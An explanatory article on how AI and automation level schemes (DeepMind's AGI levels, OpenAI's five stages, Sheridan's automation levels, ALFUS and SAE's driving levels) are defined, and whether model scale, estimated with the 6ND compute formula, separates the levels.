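# Levels of AI capability: how they are defined, and whether scale separates them

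## What a level scheme is and what scale means

A level scheme sorts AI systems into ordered grades, usually numbered and sometimes named. The best known comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose six levels of driving automation run from Level 0, a car with no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used the driving levels as a precedent in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, their scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most tasks. They argued that the driving levels had made it easier to discuss policy and progress clearly, and that AGI needed something similar. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead based its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use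 for dangerous organisms, and tied safety measures to each grade.

"Level 3" does not mean a bigger system than "Level 2", with more parameters, data and chips. Someone new to the terms may well assume it does, which is reasonable because AI companies have spent years announcing larger models. Scale may partly explain how systems reach higher levels, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Levels give an order and no distances

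The numbers in a level scheme form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not how far apart they are. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have beaten the runner in third by a hundredth of a second or by ten minutes. Relabeling levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 2, 10, 11, 50 would not change what the scheme means, because the order stays the same. Subtracting, dividing or averaging levels therefore makes no sense. Level 4 does not mean twice the capability of Level 2, and a product with one component at Level 2 and another at Level 4 does not average out at Level 3.

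The performance levels of Morris and colleagues are defined by numbers, but the relative size of the steps between them still depends on how they are measured. Level 2 starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th. In percentile points, the step from 2 to 3 (40 points) is much larger than the step from 3 to 4 (9 points). The second step is larger if measured by the share of skilled adults who still do better than the system, which falls from one half to one in ten, a factor of five, and then from one in ten to one in a hundred, a factor of ten. Neither measure is the true one. Anyone who argues that progress is speeding up because a system climbed from 3 to 4 faster than from 2 to 3 is assuming that the steps are equal.

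A level also hides differences inside itself. A system at the 51st percentile and another at the 89th are both Level 2.

### Capability, performance, generality, autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Morris and colleagues want AGI levels to depend on capability because legal and social obstacles can keep a working system out of use. As an example of the gap between capability and performance in practice, they estimate the image generator DALL-E 2 at Level 3 for the images it can produce, but perhaps Level 2 in practice, because most people struggle to write prompts that get the best out of it.

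Performance is how well a system does a particular task. A grammar checker that catches more mistakes than nine out of ten good writers performs very well at checking grammar, but it may be unable to do arithmetic. The DeepMind scheme compares systems with adults who already have the skill, so the comparison group for a test of English writing leaves out people who cannot read English.

Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. A chess program has almost none, while a chatbot that can draft a letter and explain a tax form has more, provided it does both well enough. Lowering the required performance makes every system more general. When systems are ranked on performance and generality together, some can't be ranked against each other. For example, Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, at Level 4 among narrow systems and the ChatGPT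 of 2023 at Level 1 among general ones, and there is no right answer as to which ranks higher.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and co-authors, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without its user's involvement. An agent is software that uses AI models to take actions in some environment. An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its owner to press "send" has little autonomy. If the same assistant sends replies by itself, it has a good deal more, even though the model inside hasn't changed. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. One of its examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent can do very little, but its autonomy may be high if it runs continuously in the background, unsupervised.

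### Level 2 and Level 3 in five schemes

OpenAI has a scheme too, which reached the public second-hand. In July 2024 Bloomberg reproduced an internal document that set out five stages of AGI, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed them: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. With that scheme added, and with the DeepMind paper supplying one set of levels for performance and another for autonomy, "Level 2" and "Level 3" have at least these meanings:

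| Scheme | What the levels rank | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE driving automation | How person and car divide the driving | Partial automation | Conditional automation |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | How the system compares with skilled adults | Competent | Expert |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The AI's role beside the person | AI as a consultant | AI as a collaborator |
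| Feng and co-authors, agents | The user's role beside the agent | User as a collaborator | User as a consultant |
| OpenAI's stages | The kind of work the system can do | Reasoners | Agents |

Model size appears nowhere in the table, and it appears nowhere in the criteria behind these names either.

Two of the rows use "consultant" and "collaborator" in opposite order because one describes the AI's role and the other the user's. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, the AI is first a consultant, which does a substantial part of the work but only when a person calls on it, and then a collaborator, which is an equal partner. In Feng and co-authors' scheme, the user is a collaborator at Level 2, where they work alongside the agent, divide up the tasks and can take over at any moment. At Level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the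 work. In both schemes the AI does more as the level rises.

The same level number still means different things in different schemes. Morris and colleagues place a roughly equal partnership between a person and an AI at Level 3, while Feng and co-authors place it at Level 2. A request for "Level 3 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless the buyer names the scheme.

### What "bigger" means

Scale is the size of a model and its training, which includes parameters, training data and training compute. Parameters are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A language model's training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, not the number per second, and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

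A simple approximation connects the three:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training, counting repeats. The factor of six arises because, for each token, training uses about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four in the backward pass, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

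Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

C depends on both parameters and training tokens, so one model can have more parameters than another but take less compute to train. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest Llama 3 model that van Duijn and colleagues list has 8 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It has one thirty-fifth of Gopher's parameters but took over 40 per cent more compute to train. Developers deliberately train small models on more tokens because a small model takes less compute to run.

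The formula's limits mostly concern which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how Kaplan and colleagues, in an early study of scale, left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models cause a larger discrepancy. These contain many parallel sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, so the total parameter count can grow tenfold while the arithmetic per token hardly changes. N then has to be the number of parameters active for each token, or the estimate will be far too high.

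C can also be calculated without a parameter count, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both this method and the 6ND formula, but offer the formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. In the Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to roughly 10²³ FLOP.

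### Compute spent on the answer

Inference is the use of a model after training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for a trip plan and uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary. Inference compute is the computation used to produce that answer, and it does not count toward the model's scale.

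The formula can also be used to estimate inference compute. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, which accounts for about two of the six operations per parameter. A dense 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ if the working and answer total 100,000 tokens. Compute per question rises a hundredfold, while the parameters, training data and training compute stay the same. These estimates ignore the compute used to look back over earlier text, which grows with length.

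Working through a problem before answering can change the answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle: what is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned? A system that answered immediately said a sugar cube. A reasoning system, which writes out intermediate steps first, considered a pencil and a candle before settling on the right answer, a coffee bean. Developers also spend training compute on teaching models to reason this way, so training and inference compute often rise together, though they are different quantities. A test result describes a model using a particular amount of inference compute, and the same model may fall on different sides of a boundary depending on that amount.

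### Defining a level and causing a system to reach it

The question of whether scale alone separates the levels combines two questions. The first is whether size defines a level, so that the criterion at the boundary is a number of parameters or FLOP. The second is whether making a system larger causes it to meet the criterion, whatever that criterion is.

Driving licences show the difference. Hours of practice help people pass the test, so an examiner who knew only the hours could guess fairly well who would pass. But anyone who passes gets the same licence, whether they practised for ten hours or sixty. If a country made forty hours compulsory, hours would become part of the definition of a licensed driver, even for learners who didn't need them.

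Reading the five schemes in the table is enough to establish that none of them defines its levels by scale. Some laws do use size as a criterion. The European Commission uses training compute as a first indication that a model counts as general-purpose, but it calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the property that matters. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained solely to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the amount in the criterion. The Commission does not regard this model as general-purpose if transcription is all it does competently.

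It is harder to establish what causes the differences between levels, and the answer may well differ between dimensions. For performance, scale is an obvious candidate. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text it has not seen, falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. But none of the five schemes defines a boundary by loss, so evidence is still needed that better prediction moves a system from Competent to Expert.

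Autonomy levels are less closely tied to scale. Feng and colleagues describe one example agent at each of their five levels while keeping its model, tools and environment fixed, so the level changes without any change in scale. Scale can still matter indirectly, by making it sensible to hand over more of the work. This is roughly what Morris and colleagues mean when they write that capabilities "unlock" ways of working with AI without determining them.

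The word "alone" makes the causal claim stronger than most believers in scale would want. In 2024 Axios described optimists as expecting AGI to emerge from language models as they grew, trained on more data and benefited from new techniques for refining them after initial training (post-training). Even this view relied on something besides scale. Sceptics thought the cost, energy and data needs of ever larger models would exceed developers' resources first. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that improvements increasingly came from post-training and extra inference compute, though larger initial training runs still helped. If a developer changes all of these between one model and the next, and the new model reaches a higher level, no one can tell from that result how much of the gain came from size.

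## Choosing what the levels rank

Anyone who writes a level scheme first has to decide what the levels rank. The scheme can rank a single property or rate several properties separately. Engineers who design remotely controlled machines have argued over this choice for decades, and their arguments also apply to AI schemes.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and especially the vehicles' mechanical arms. An operator on the surface can move such an arm by hand, or can teach it once how to unscrew a nut and let a computer repeat the movement. Many other arrangements lie between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything, and Sheridan and Verplank put ten of them in order. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types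 and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed a revised version of the list, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
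6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The list broadly ranks how little control the person has, but what changes from one level to the next varies. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at Level 5 and goes ahead at Level 6. From Level 7 to Level 9, the computer may do the same work, and only its reporting differs. If an engineer turns off a Level 7 system's automatic reports but leaves them available on request, the system moves up to Level 8 without being able to do anything new.

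### Rating four functions separately

The ten levels also leave out part of what a system does. In the 2000 paper, the list is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", but a system also has to get information, make sense of it and carry out whatever it or its operator has chosen. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far.

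For example, a bank's fraud detection software records every card payment and scores each one for signs of fraud. When a score is high, the software recommends blocking the card, and a clerk approves or refuses. If the clerk approves, the software freezes the card and texts the customer. Three of the four functions are fully automatic, while the decision is at Level 5 on the list above.

A very different system could also be at Level 5. Suppose that at another bank the clerk has to gather payment records by hand from several databases before the software can recommend anything. The decision works the same way, so the level is the same, but this bank needs many more clerks to check the same number of payments. A clerk there will also probably notice if one database stops sending records, whereas at the first bank nobody has the job of looking. A manager choosing between the systems would want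 to know about both differences, but the level doesn't show them.

A set of levels can take several functions into account and still lose information. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels as an alternative to giving each task entirely to a person or a machine. They hoped that operators who stayed involved would understand the situation better and cope better when they had to step in. Their ten levels depend on who monitors the situation, who generates options, who selects one and who carries it out. Ten levels can't represent every way to divide these four jobs, because there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways even if each job goes entirely to one side, and sharing a job adds more.

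Four ratings describe a system better than one, but they may not predict how people will behave when they use it. In a response to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems of real control rooms and similar settings.

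### Adding the mission and the surroundings

A scheme that counts only human involvement would give a washing machine a very high level, because it needs nobody during a wash. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) used this example in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* to explain why human involvement wasn't enough. ALFUS is a framework for robots and vehicles with no operator aboard, which a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been developing since 2003. It separately rates human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The washing machine scores high on the first and low on the other two. The group's members also discussed an ant, which scores roughly the same way. An ant and a military robot may both act without human help, but they do very different things in very different places.

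An evaluator rates a system by breaking its mission into tasks and subtasks, scoring the smallest subtasks on a set of measures, and combining the scores into a rating from 0 to 10 on each dimension. One measure of human independence is the share of time a person spends interacting with the system. The reference values are 66 to 95 per cent at Level 1, 36 to 65 per cent at Level 4, 6 to 35 per cent at Level 7 and close to zero at Level 10.

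Combining scores requires weights, and here the framework was unfinished. In one worked example, a subtask scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of measures. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With these weights, dividing by the number of measures would combine two perfect scores of 10 into an 11. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to one. Until they had better guidelines, they allowed only weights of one and zero, so a measure either counts in full or is excluded.

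They also saw that an average score can hide a disabling weakness. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out complex manoeuvres, however good its planning software is. In such cases they recommended using the lower score.

The group considered combining all three dimensions into one index, but the general view was that this oversimplified. The framework includes three possible designs for the same machine, each with ratings that add up to 15:

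| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The second design does a simple job with little help. The third does a complicated job, but only in easy surroundings, so it would be a poor choice for searching a collapsed building. A buyer could not tell the two apart in this way from the sums alone.

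Using separate dimensions has its own problems. Mission and environment overlap, because trees in a vehicle's path are part of its environment and also make its mission harder. It is also hard to rate an environment without saying which machine has to deal with it. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but the small one can use a bridge too narrow for the large one, so the harder route for one vehicle is the easier route for the other.

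### The case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board, a US military advisory committee, wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the Defense Department's many studies of levels had done little to help designers and had in some ways done harm.

One objection was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone might hold its course without help while an operator chooses where to point the camera and an officer must approve any use of weapons. This division of work may change during landing. Calling a drone "Level 6" therefore describes, at best, one function during one part of a mission.

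The Defense Science Board also thought that military planners had misread Sheridan. In its account, his levels were a way to describe how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment, but planners had treated them as a development roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the last. Engineers then built the functions needed for the next level instead of looking for the combination of human and machine that would do the mission best. According to the Board, the resulting designs were brittle, needed extra staff to fill the gaps, and adapted poorly to new missions. Talk of levels also made commanders more afraid of machines acting beyond anyone's control, although people supervise all such systems to some degree.

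Sheridan seems to have agreed that the levels had been misused. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

The first of these objections is the best supported, because it follows from how the machines work and anyone can check it against an example. It is harder to show that levels caused the brittle designs. The Board relied on its review of earlier studies and on what its members had seen in the armed services, and it also described other likely causes. The military had rushed many unmanned systems into war zones without enough training, support or time to work out how to use them. Some of those systems would probably have disappointed their users even if nobody had defined levels.

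In place of levels, the Board proposed to examine each design from three angles:

- who uses the autonomy, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander;
- how the division of work changes over the course of a mission;
- what the design gives up, for example when better performance in expected conditions makes it less able to cope with surprises.

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Defense Department briefing to industry, still included this framework. The framework gives designers useful questions, but it doesn't give a short answer to someone who wants to know how autonomous a machine is.

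People do want that short answer. In 2007, Huang and colleagues reported that military users had struggled for years to find a common way of stating what they needed. Those users wanted shared terms so that different organisations could compare systems, and something simple enough to explain to decision makers. The demand continued after the Board's advice. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) described how equipment and vehicle makers had set up levels of automation to fit their own industries. People kept finding a use for levels, though that doesn't show that the levels worked well.

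A shorthand can meet the Board's first objection if it names the function as well as the level. "Navigation at Level 7, weapon release at Level 5" is slightly longer than "Level 6" and much harder to misunderstand. It still doesn't identify who is responsible for the outcome, which is one of the criticisms of levels that Kaber collected, as EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports. Naming the function also doesn't make levels suitable as a development plan, because a higher level may not be what the mission needs.

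### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scheme puts everything on one ladder. The company presented it at a staff meeting in July 2024, and, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, planned to share it more widely. Managers told employees that OpenAI's systems were at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. The descriptions that reached the press are only a few words long, but they are enough to show that the property being ranked changes at every step:

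| Level | What the system can do | What is new compared with the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language | |
| 2. Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level | How hard the problems are |
| 3. Agents | Take actions | Whether the system can act |
| 4. Innovators | Help with invention | Whether the results are original |
| 5. Organizations | Do the work of an organization | How much work it does, and of how many kinds |

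A system could therefore have the property that defines one level but lack the property that defines the level below. Software that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low takes actions, but it can't solve hard problems. A program that proposes new molecules to chemists may help with invention without taking any actions itself. Many taxi companies and grocery shops run well without anyone who has a doctorate, so doing an organization's work may not require Level 2 reasoning.

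The order makes more sense as OpenAI's forecast of what it would build first. If the forecast turns out wrong, the scheme needs a rule for systems that skip a step. For example, a system might reason well and help with inventions but be unable to take actions. It would be at Level 4 if a system's level is the highest description it meets, but at Level 2 if it must also meet all the lower descriptions. It is unclear from the published wording which rule applies.

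The individual descriptions are vague too. Axios objected that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI, in which case OpenAI had only replaced one unclear term with others. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes Level 2 more fully as basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate who has no tools. This description doesn't specify the subject, which problems are used or how many the system has to get right.

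Level 3 has no standard of reliability. As described, it requires only that a system can take actions, so an agent that fails half the time would qualify, as would one that needs permission for every click. The Decoder nevertheless matched Level 3 to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that reliable agents would take another two generations of models.

Goldman's main complaint was that AGI appeared nowhere on a scale meant to track progress towards it. She asked whether it arrived at Level 4, Level 5 or a later level not yet listed. She also suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI, since being close to Level 2 suggested that the company was neither falling behind nor racing dangerously ahead. The Decoder equated Level 5 with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as surpassing people at most economically valuable work. The two don't match very well,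 because software that could run a taxi company would do the work of an organization but might be useless at most other work.

### Comparing a stronger system with a more independent one

Two systems are hard to rank on a single ladder when each is ahead on a different dimension. System A finds almost every mistake in a company's accounts but waits for approval before each correction. System B finds only the simpler mistakes, but it corrects them overnight with nobody watching. Suppose an evaluator rates both from 0 to 10. System A gets 8 for capability and 3 for autonomy, and System B gets 5 for capability and 7 for autonomy.

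To rank them, the evaluator has to decide how much each dimension matters. Let *w* be the weight on capability, between 0 and 1, and let autonomy have the rest:

Score of A = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

Score of B = 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, B scores higher, 6 to 5.5. With a weight of 0.7 on capability, A scores higher, 6.5 to 5.6. If the evaluator instead uses each system's lower rating, as Huang and colleagues suggested for some cases, B scores higher, 5 to 3.

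Because levels give only an order, the evaluator could also relabel capability level 8 as 9.5 without changing anything else. With equal weights, A would then win by 6.25 to 6, although neither system had changed.

Some systems can be ranked without choosing weights. A System C with 8 for capability and 7 for autonomy would be at least as good as A and B on both dimensions and better than each of them on one, so it ranks above both as long as each dimension has some weight. The order of A and B does depend on the weights, and how to weight the dimensions depends on what somebody wants the systems for. An accountant who has to sign off every correction gains little from B's independence, while a shopkeeper with no accountant may gain a lot. Someone assessing risk might worry most about B, because its mistakes could pile up overnight.

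Since autonomy is partly a design decision, A's developer might be able to remove the approval step in an afternoon and raise its autonomy from 3 to 7. With equal weights, A's combined score would rise from 5.5 to 7.5. If the approval step stayed, even a perfect 10 for capability would raise the combined score only to 6.5. Someone who saw only the combined score might easily mistake the design change for a major improvement in the model.

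## Separating Level 2 from Level 3 in driving automation

The SAE levels classify driving systems largely by whether the carmaker lets the software drive alone or requires a person to keep checking it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), usually called J3016, defines these levels. It is probably the most fully specified level scheme in wide use. SAE revised it in 2021 with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and again in September 2026. In all three editions, the level depends on which parts of the driving the system performs and which it leaves to a person.

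### Dividing up the driving

J3016 divides up what it calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver has to do from moment to moment in traffic:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- watching the road, which includes detecting and recognising objects and events and preparing a response;
- carrying out the response;
- planning manoeuvres, such as when to change lanes;
- making the vehicle noticeable to others, with lights, signals or gestures.

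Choosing a destination and a route is not part of the driving task, so a navigation app that plans a whole journey automates none of that task.

Object and event detection and response means watching the road and responding to what happens on it. It includes seeing a ladder fall off a van, recognising that it isn't a shadow, and braking or steering around it.

The standard uses the term "fallback" for the response when a part fails or the car is about to leave the conditions that its system can handle. A person who performs the fallback may carry on driving by hand, but a system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE text of 2021 (iTeh Standards), defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull on to the hard shoulder and switch on its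 hazard lights, or stop in its lane.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions the developer built it for, such as road type, location, speed, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so this vehicle is outside its domain at dusk even if it is still on the base.

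The last term is the fallback-ready user, a person who isn't driving but can take over. This person has to be "receptive", which is less demanding than watching. SAE International compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without having monitored it. A fallback-ready user should notice a request to take over, or feel the car pull hard to one side when part of the steering breaks. Under the standard, they don't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror.

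### Five questions from Level 0 to Level 5

SAE International sorts features by five criteria and also draws a simplified decision diagram. Put as questions and asked in order, the criteria lead to a level at the first "no":

| Question about the feature | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it steer, or control speed, on a sustained basis? | 0 |
| Does it do both at the same time? | 1 |
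| Does it also perform all of the object and event detection and response? | 2 |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? | 3 |
| Can it drive in all conditions that a human driver could manage? | 4 |

A feature that gets five yeses is at Level 5.

The word "sustained" in the first question rules out automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Ordinary cruise control also fails the first question, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control passes because it adjusts the speed to keep a gap, but it is only Level 1 because it doesn't steer. If the car also keeps itself centered in its lane, the combined feature reaches the third question.

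A Level 2 feature can detect some things, such as the markings it needs to follow a lane, but the driver has to deal with events that it can't recognise or respond to. A feature that needs no such help within its domain moves on to the fourth question. The word "whenever" matters in that question, because a feature that can stop safely if there is an empty hard shoulder, but needs a person if there isn't one, is at Level 3.

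The fifth question separates Level 4, such as a robotaxi that serves part of a city, from Level 5, a car that can go anywhere. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, as the example of Level 4. A car that can go literally anywhere might be impossible, so SAE allows Level 5 some exceptions. The car may stop for a flood or blizzard that would also stop a human driver, and it may stay inside the United States if the reason is the law in Canada and Mexico rather than a limit of the technology. According to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

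As in the older automation scales, the levels don't all differ in the same way. The first four questions are about who does what, and the fifth is about where and when. SAE International acknowledges that these two kinds of question are independent and that it merged them for simplicity. As a result, a high level can be technically easy to reach. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, because nothing else can get on to the track. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

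SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make the numbers only names. It explicitly does not use them to rank the technology, so Level 4 need not be better or more sophisticated than Level 3, and carmakers need not introduce it later. But the levels do have an order in how they divide the driving. As the number rises, the system takes on more of the driving and keeps what it did at lower levels, and SAE's document also describes a "step-wise progression" through the levels. At the very top, the order also applies to the conditions in which the system can drive.

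### The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver performs the rest of the driving task and supervises the system. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, and a user stays ready to take over.

Suppose there is a mattress in the road. With a Level 2 feature engaged, the driver should be watching for such hazards and should brake if the car doesn't, without waiting for a warning. With a Level 3 feature engaged, the user may be reading, so the car has to handle the mattress itself or alert the user early enough for a typical person to take over. Under the 2021 text, the car is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert.

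A driver's eyes are a better guide than their hands to whether a system is Level 2 or Level 3, though people often describe the boundary by both. Kommersant, for example, labels Level 2 "hands off" and Level 3 "eyes off". Hands are a poor guide because the rules on hands-free driving vary by country. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that China prohibits it for both advanced Level 2 systems and Level 3, while the United States never formally prohibited it. An American driver with both hands off the wheel may therefore be using a lower level than a Chinese user who has to hold it. Eyes are still an inexact guide. SAE points out that people driving ordinary cars are still monitoring the road when they look away briefly to adjust the heating or read a sign.

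The hardest part of the distinction to define exactly is how complete the system's detection has to be. A Level 2 feature misses "some events", but any real system will eventually miss something. Suppose System P overlooks one hazard in 100,000 hours of driving, and its developer requires the driver to watch the road. System Q overlooks one in 10,000 hours, and its developer tells the user that watching isn't necessary. Under J3016, P is at Level 2, and Q is at Level 3 if its developer designed it to do the whole driving task and to ask for help when it needs any. The standard sets no error rate at which either system would change level, so finding out which car is less likely to hit an obstacle requires knowing their error rates as well as their levels.

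### Features, vehicles and design intent

A level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is switched on. SAE International describes a single vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The same vehicle is at Level 0 when its owner drives it by hand. "A Level 3 car" therefore usually means a car with at least one Level 3 feature. An exception is a vehicle that only ever drives itself, which in effect has the same level as its feature.

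The four features may share much of their hardware and software. A driver whose car has all four can go from Level 2 to Level 3 by switching on a different feature in a traffic jam, without installing a larger model or a faster computer.

A full description of a driving automation feature includes both its level and its operational design domain. SAE calls this combination a usage specification, for example "Level 3 in heavy traffic on motorways".

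The roles in J3016 are the ones the developer designed, together with the instructions it gives to users. They don't depend on how well the car or the person performs on a particular day. The standard works through several cases:

- A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver.
- A user who has fallen asleep behind the wheel with a Level 3 feature engaged is still the fallback-ready user.
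- A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4.
- A prototype with a Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it on public roads.

In the last case, the level depends on the intended design. Somebody watching the prototype from the pavement would see a person behind the wheel checking the car and sometimes correcting it, just as a Level 2 driver does. The prototype differs from Level 2 because nobody is meant to have that job in the finished product. The autonomy levels for software agents also follow the design, so the same difficulty is likely to arise with them.

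SAE gives a practical reason for relying on intent, which is that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. To confirm Level 4 by testing alone, an evaluator would have to show that the feature never needs a person, whatever the failure or the conditions within its domain. The manufacturer normally assigns the level because it knows how it built the feature and what it expects of users.

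### Mercedes, BMW and Tesla

Mercedes-Benz moved from Level 3 down to Level 2 while extending its software to harder driving environments. Honda sold the first car with a Level 3 feature in 2021, according to Kommersant, and Mercedes followed in 2023. The Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, had a narrow operational design domain. S&P Global describes Level 3 systems that worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. Customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for such systems, which regularly switched themselves off.

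In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, in favour of a supervised Level 2 system that drives in cities. The city system ranks lower because the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct any mistakes. Its driving is surely harder, since city streets have junctions, cyclists, delivery vans and children, and a slow motorway has hardly any of these. But the level depends on the answer to the third question in the table, however difficult the driving is.

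BMW made a similar decision. S&P Global reports that the company is dropping its Personal Pilot system from the updated 7 Series this year. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a workable business model emerged. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

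S&P Global attributes the retreat to high costs, limited usefulness, weak demand and slow regulation. Liability made all of these problems worse. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 feature is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A company that has to pay for the car's mistakes has good reason to let it drive only where mistakes are rare, and a feature that works on few roads at low speeds is hard to sell. This doesn't show that Level 3 is technically out of reach, but it does suggest that the promise manufacturers make to Level 3 users is expensive, however good the software is.

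Equipment is part of that cost. S&P Global lists lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data among the requirements of Level 3. We can infer little about the size of a model from the number of sensors it uses. We would need the parameter counts and computing power of both Mercedes systems to tell whether they differed in scale.

Tesla's cars were also at Level 2 when Elon Musk was predicting that they would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, according to The Robot Report, which noted that the company had had to backtrack on the claim. Kommersant still listed Tesla among the makers of Level 2 systems in early 2026. S&P Global explains that Tesla could offer hands-free driving while leaving liability with its customers because the United States had no formal ban.

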